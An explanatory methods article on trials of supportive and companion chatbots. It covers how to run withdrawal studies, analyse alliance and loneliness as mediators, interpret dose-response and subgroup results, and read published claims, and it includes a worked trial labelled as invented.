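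Substitute care protects participants but can make the harm of losing an assistant harder to measure. If only those who lose the assistant get a weekly call from a counsellor, the calls may hide that harm. The fairest solution is to offer every group the same human support and record who uses it. Trials would then measure how people cope with losing an assistant when other help is available, though most users face harder conditions. In 22 of the 30 events that Do and colleagues collected, the company offered no practical help with the transition, and in 20 it gave no adequate warning.

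In *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), users who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure, while those who thought a change could be reversed got stuck trying to fix it. Researchers should therefore give a firm date for the end of access and let people save their conversations and stop earlier if they prefer. They should also write the assistant's last message themselves and use the same one in every group, because a farewell such as "I'll miss you" would be another prompt to return.

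## Analysing the results, with a worked trial

By the end of a withdrawal trial, researchers have alliance ratings, message counts, dependence scores and several months of symptom data. Random assignment makes comparisons between the warm and plain groups fair, but not comparisons between users who felt close to the assistant and those who didn't, or between heavy and light users. Many claims about why supportive AI helps or harms people depend on the latter comparisons.

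### Why randomising the assistant doesn't randomise the alliance

Researchers use mediation analysis to estimate how much of a treatment's effect passes through a mediator, such as the alliance. They usually begin with a path diagram:

```
                    Hopefulness
                    /         \
                   v           v
Assistant --a--> Alliance --b--> Improvement
    \                                ^
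     \-------------- c' ------------/
```

Here *a* is the effect of a warm assistant on the alliance, *b* is the effect of the alliance on improvement, and *c'* is the effect of a warm assistant on improvement by other routes. The effect through the alliance is *a* × *b*, and the total effect is *a* × *b* + *c'*.

The trial randomly assigns who gets the warm assistant, so it gives a fair estimate of *a* and of the total effect. But it doesn't randomise how strong an alliance people form. Of two people with the same warm assistant, the one who arrived more hopeful may form a stronger alliance and also recover faster. Researchers estimate *b* by comparing people like these, so the estimate has the same weakness as the correlation between alliance and outcome in psychotherapy.

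The error can be large. Suppose warmth raises the alliance by 0.5 SD. It also raises improvement by 0.20 SD, but only because users of the warm assistant do more of the exercises, and the alliance itself has no effect. Hopeful people form better alliances and recover better, which produces a correlation of 0.30 between alliance and improvement among people with the same assistant. Researchers would take *b* to be 0.30 and calculate that 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 SD of the improvement came through the alliance. They would wrongly attribute three-quarters of the benefit to the alliance, and a larger trial would make them more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

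Part of the alliance may form before treatment. In *Therapeutic change may begin before the therapist and patient*, 100 people with depression rated the alliance twice before they met their therapist. Changes between those ratings predicted how the alliance later developed and how much patients improved. The therapist's manner can't have caused those early changes, though hope about the coming treatment might have.

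Researchers can do better by changing the suspected mediator directly. If they think warmth works by getting people to do the exercises, they can randomly give half of each group a strong reminder to do them. Warmth's advantage should shrink among people who do the exercises anyway. They can also calculate how strong a hidden influence would need to be to explain the result. In the example, a trait that correlated at about 0.55 with both alliance and improvement would be enough, since 0.55 × 0.55 is about 0.30.

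### Alliance, engagement and symptoms in the Kai trial

Shoshani and colleagues used a path model to study why students improved with Kai. The paper's abstract gives 0.31 for alliance and engagement, and −0.58 for symptom improvement. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports −0.58 as the link between engagement and symptoms, though it is easy to misread in the abstract as the link between alliance and symptoms. The arithmetic supports ReachMD's version, because the article gives the path from alliance through engagement to symptoms as −0.18, which is 0.31 × −0.58.

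So a student whose alliance was one SD above average tended to be 0.31 SD more engaged and, through that engagement, to have symptoms 0.18 SD milder. Treating −0.58 as the link between alliance and symptoms would overestimate this indirect link about threefold.

The alliance ratings came only from students who used Kai, so we can't use random assignment to interpret them. At least three explanations fit the figures equally well, because in a simple model with three variables they all imply the same correlations (0.31, −0.58 and −0.18). Students who felt understood may have used Kai more, which may have eased their symptoms. Or students who were already recovering may have had more energy for the exercises, and grown fonder of Kai as they did them. Or students with more free time may have used Kai more, and both liked it better and improved as a result.

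Students who thought Kai was warm and professional tended to use it more, and students who used it more tended to have milder symptoms. This fits the idea that a good alliance works by keeping people engaged, which would have been hard to defend if the alliance had been unrelated to engagement. But we can't conclude that a warmer Kai would have helped more, because all these students used the same Kai.

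Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, fitted a similar model to 329 Kai users, apparently from the same trial. They combined loneliness, low social support and insecure attachment into one score. Students with higher scores sent more messages (0.41), and those who sent more messages ended up less anxious (−0.44). After allowing for messages, they found almost no link between the combined score and anxiety (−0.02). They call this full mediation, which means only that the number of messages can statistically account for the link. They hadn't planned this analysis, and they advise caution.

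A good alliance doesn't guarantee a good result, either. *Anna vs. Judith* reports a trial in which 102 adults with social anxiety either received one of two AI therapies or stayed on a waiting list. Users of both therapies formed an alliance early and kept it, but after four weeks neither group was significantly less anxious than the waiting-list group.

### Seeing a mind in the chatbot

Besides the alliance, researchers have proposed anthropomorphism, or seeing human qualities in something that isn't human, as a mediator. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) studied it in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how much they thought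 the activity had affected their relationships.

The researchers then analysed each group separately. They expected people who wanted company to see more of a mind in the chatbot, and therefore to report that it had affected their social lives more.

| Link | Replika | Word games |
|---|---|---|
| From wanting company to anthropomorphism | 0.54 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| From anthropomorphism to perceived social impact | 0.30 | 0.31 |
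| Whole path through anthropomorphism | 0.16 | 0.02 (not significant) |

People who wanted company saw more of a mind in Replika, but the link between anthropomorphism and social impact was just as strong for word games. A word game is unlikely to affect people's friendships by seeming conscious, so some participants may have given high ratings to everything.

The outcome was also participants' own opinion of how much the activity had affected them, for better or worse. On a separate 18-question scale of social health, anthropomorphism made no detectable difference. The path starts with how much participants already wanted company, so it doesn't include the only factor assigned at random.

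Guingrich and Graziano conclude that the mediation is specific to the chatbot, because the path was significant for Replika and not for word games. They would need to test the difference between the two paths to support that conclusion. The 95% interval for the Replika path runs from 0.03 to 0.33, so its true value could be very close to the 0.02 for word games.

The comparison between the randomised groups is easier to trust. Replika users wanted company more than the word-game players did after one and two weeks, but not after three. Among people who answered a follow-up survey four weeks after the study, 22% of the Replika users said they had carried on using the app, compared with 62% of the word-game players who said they had carried on playing. Ten minutes a day with a companion app therefore doesn't have to become a habit, at least for people who started because researchers paid them.

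Researchers could test anthropomorphism as a cause by randomly assigning people to an assistant that talks about its feelings or one that reminds them it is a program. They would also need to check whether people's friendships changed, as well as their opinions of those friendships.

### Changes within a person and differences between people

A study can follow people for a year and still mostly compare them with one another. Suppose Maya and Ben each complete four surveys, reporting how many days a week they talk to a chatbot and how lonely they feel on a scale from 1 to 5.

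| | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's days of use | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Maya's loneliness | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben's days of use | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Ben's loneliness | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Across all eight pairs of answers, use and loneliness correlate at 0.84, because Ben is lonelier than Maya and uses the chatbot more. But each of them is less lonely when they use it more, which we can see by subtracting each person's own average from their answers. Ben averages 5.5 days of use and a loneliness score of 4.5, so in summer he uses the chatbot half a day more than his average and scores half a point lower on loneliness.

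Comparisons between people can give mixed results. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that people in Guangzhou who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who didn't. Among users, however, those more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier. The researchers surveyed everyone only once, so they couldn't check whether anyone's loneliness had changed.

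The best-known survey to track changes over time is Folk and Dunn's (2026) *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* They questioned 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times, four months apart. At each wave, 26% to 30% had used chatbots for social purposes, including advice on life decisions as well as company (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*).

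People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later. People who increased their use also tended to feel more isolated four months after that. As in the session-by-session studies of therapy, stable differences between people can't explain this pattern.

Something that changes over time could still affect both chatbot use and isolation. For example, the slow end of a friendship might lead a man to talk to a chatbot more and later leave him isolated. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as moving house or breaking up with a partner, but a friendship can fade without any such event.

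The result also depended on the measure. Emotional isolation was measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but those who used chatbots more did not later feel significantly less connected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains that the broader measure captures a more stable self-image, which we wouldn't expect a chatbot to change. That is plausible, but the isolation result may also be partly chance. Only 979 people answered all four surveys, and Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory.

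Dunn also describes an experiment that randomly assigned university students to talk to a supportive chatbot, talk to another student or write in a journal. Loneliness fell most among those who talked to another student, and the chatbot was no better than the journal. This is good evidence that a chatbot is a poor substitute for company, but weaker evidence that it makes people lonelier.

### Dose and response

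If a treatment works, a larger dose often works better, up to a point. A dose-response curve shows how the outcome changes with the dose, but it is misleading if people choose their own dose. In the Kai trial, each additional 100 messages was associated with roughly 1 point less anxiety at the end, on a scale from 0 to 21, among students who started out equally anxious. Fang and colleagues found instead that heavier users fared worse, but the researchers didn't assign the amount of use in either trial.

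To get a trustworthy curve, researchers would have to assign the dose. Suppose they randomly offer people 0, 20, 40 or 60 minutes a day with the assistant, and the 20-, 40- and 60-minute groups improve by 0.20, 0.30 and 0.10 SD more than the 0-minute group. People do best with 40 minutes and lose most of the benefit at 60. But a straight line through all four results rises by only 0.04 SD for every extra 20 minutes, so researchers who relied on it might conclude that the dose hardly matters. Kirk and colleagues found a similar peak when they varied relationship-seeking across five levels.

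Researchers should say beforehand that they will look for a peak, because a flexible enough curve will show one even when fitted to random noise. They should also compare people by how much time they were offered, regardless of how much they used. Someone who was offered 60 minutes and stopped after ten may have stopped because the assistant wasn't helping.

### Lonely and anxiously attached users

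An assistant might be good for most people and bad for those with nobody else to talk to, which is a reason to analyse subgroups. In their analysis of 977 students, Shoshani and colleagues tested whether loneliness, social support, anxious attachment or avoidant attachment (discomfort with closeness and with relying on others) changed Kai's effect on five outcomes. Six of these 20 tests were significant.

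If Kai worked equally well for everyone, we would still expect about one of the 20 tests to give a significant result. The chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, if the tests were independent. A common but rather strict remedy is to divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.0025. Only two of the six significant results meet this threshold. Compared with the waiting list, Kai reduced anxiety and depression more among lonelier students. The reduction in anxiety was 2.9 points for students with high loneliness and 1.1 points for those with low loneliness. The result for anxious attachment narrowly misses the threshold (*p* = 0.004). The other three have *p*-values between 0.02 and 0.04 and could easily be false alarms.

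So lonely students probably did benefit more from Kai. The 51 loneliest also spent more time with it, about 124 minutes a week compared with 61 for the 71 least lonely. The researchers report no measure of dependence, so we can't rule out that the students who benefited most were also the most likely to become dependent.

Other studies seem to contradict this result. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social contacts who seek emotional support from AI companions. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which companion use was associated with higher well-being, most strongly among very lonely people. It also cites studies that link heavy use to loneliness and dependence. Guingrich and Graziano compared 31 more vulnerable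 Replika users with 47 others and found no significant difference in perceived social impact, but with groups that small, they could have missed a fairly large one.

These findings partly concern different questions. Lonely people who use a companion may be worse off than other users and still be better off than they would have been without it. The Kai trial is more informative about whether a companion helps lonely people, because it compared lonely students who had Kai with lonely students who were waiting for it.

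Another common mistake is to conclude that two groups differ because an effect is significant in one but not in the other. One month after treatment in *Anna vs. Judith*, users of the psychodynamic AI were significantly less anxious than people on the waiting list (0.65 SD), while the difference for users of the CBT version was not significant (0.51 SD). The two effects differ by only 0.14 SD, which could easily be due to chance in groups of about 34 people, so the results don't show that only the psychodynamic version had a lasting effect. To show that warmth affects lonely users differently, researchers have to test whether its effect on them differs from its effect on everyone else.

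### An invented trial

The following trial is invented, but its design is feasible. Researchers randomly assign 1,600 adults with mild or moderate depression to four versions of an assistant, 400 to each. Each version is either warm or plain, and either does or doesn't prompt users to stay or return. After eight weeks, the researchers remove access for a randomly chosen half of each group. For simplicity, everyone answers every questionnaire.

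After eight weeks, symptoms have improved by 0.70 SD in the 800 people with a warm assistant and by 0.50 SD in the 800 with a plain one, so warmth adds 0.20 SD. The standard error is √(2/800) = 0.05, and the 95% interval is 0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.05, or 0.10 to 0.30. If the PHQ-9 has an SD of 5 points, the benefit is 1 point. That is real but small, since most patients would want a change of about 5 points. The benefit is the same with and without prompts.

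**Dependence.** The table shows each group's average dependence, in SDs above the plain assistant without prompts.

| | No prompts | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Warm | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Effect of warmth | 0.05 | 0.30 |

Each effect of warmth is a difference between two groups of 400 people, so its standard error is √(2/400) = 0.071. The interval runs from −0.09 to 0.19 without prompts and from 0.16 to 0.44 with them. The interaction is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 SD, with a standard error of √(0.071² + 0.071²) = 0.10 and an interval of 0.05 to 0.45.

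Three months after the 800 people lost access, those who had the warm assistant are still 0.16 SD better off than those who had the plain one. This again compares 400 people with 400 others, so the interval is 0.02 to 0.30. The researchers should say only that some of the benefit seems to have lasted. Their estimate is that 80% of it lasted (0.16 / 0.20), but even if the original 0.20 were exact, the interval would run from 10% to 150%.

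These results suggest that benefit and dependence come from separable ingredients. Warmth helped people equally whether or not the assistant prompted them to stay, but it clearly raised dependence only when the assistant did. If one mechanism produced both, dependence should also have risen with the benefit in the groups without prompts.

Warmth without prompts could still raise dependence by as much as 0.19 SD. To rule out an increase above 0.10 SD, the researchers would need about 3,070 people per group, assuming the estimate stayed at 0.05. The lasting benefit is also less certain for the warm assistant without prompts, which is the version a careful designer would build. Only 200 people with that version lost access, along with 200 who had the plain version. If the difference between these groups was also 0.16 SD, its interval would run from −0.04 to 0.36.

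The trial also had no group without an assistant, so the 0.50 SD improvement in the plain group might have happened anyway.

### The same average, three explanations

Warmth raised dependence by an average of (0.05 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.175 SD across people with and without prompts. If the researchers published only this average, readers couldn't tell which explanation it supported. The table shows three sets of results with the same average. In each, warmth improves symptoms by 0.20 SD, and half the participants scored as lonely before the trial.

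| Effect of warmth on dependence | Separable ingredients | One mechanism | Depends on the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without prompts | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| With prompts | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Lonely half | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Other half | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

In the one-mechanism results, warmth raises dependence by 0.17 SD (0.03 to 0.31) even without prompts, and the prompts barely change warmth's effect. Two mechanisms could still be responsible, with empathy producing the benefit and constant validation producing the dependence. The researchers would have to vary empathy and validation separately to find out.

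Warmth raises dependence by 0.33 SD among lonely people and by 0.02 SD among the others, a difference of 0.31 SD (0.11 to 0.51). This difference is persuasive only if the researchers planned the comparison by loneliness before the trial began.

The withdrawal result is more useful for deciding whether warmth is worth having than for choosing between the explanations. After losing access, the warm group had an advantage of 0.16 SD. If the advantage had been 0.00, the benefit of warmth would have lasted only as long as access. If it had been −0.15 SD (−0.29 to −0.01), people would have been better off in the long run with the plain assistant, even though they felt better with the warm one while they had it.

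### A checklist for published claims

1. What did the researchers assign by chance? If they randomised the assistant but the claim is about alliance, loneliness or hours of use, treat it as a correlation.
2. How large is the difference between the groups? In *Anna vs. Judith*, users of the two AI therapies improved by 0.79 and 0.72 SD over four weeks, but they did only 0.43 and 0.18 SD better than people on the waiting list.
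3. Did anything else change along with the warmth, such as agreement, self-disclosure, prompts to stay or time spent?
4. Did the researchers include everyone they randomised? In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, peer counselling had a significant benefit only when the researchers left out people who hadn't completed the study.
5. What questions did participants answer? "Dependence" may mean only that they intend to come back, and "loneliness" may be a single question.
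6. How many outcomes and subgroups did the researchers test, and which had they chosen beforehand?
7. What happened after access ended, and how many people were still answering? About 35% of each group in the Kai trial had dropped out by the three-month follow-up, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*.
8. Is the headline stronger than the paper? The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) told readers that talking to a chatbot "will just make you lonelier". Folk and Dunn, whose survey it was reporting, had urged caution about drawing strong conclusions.
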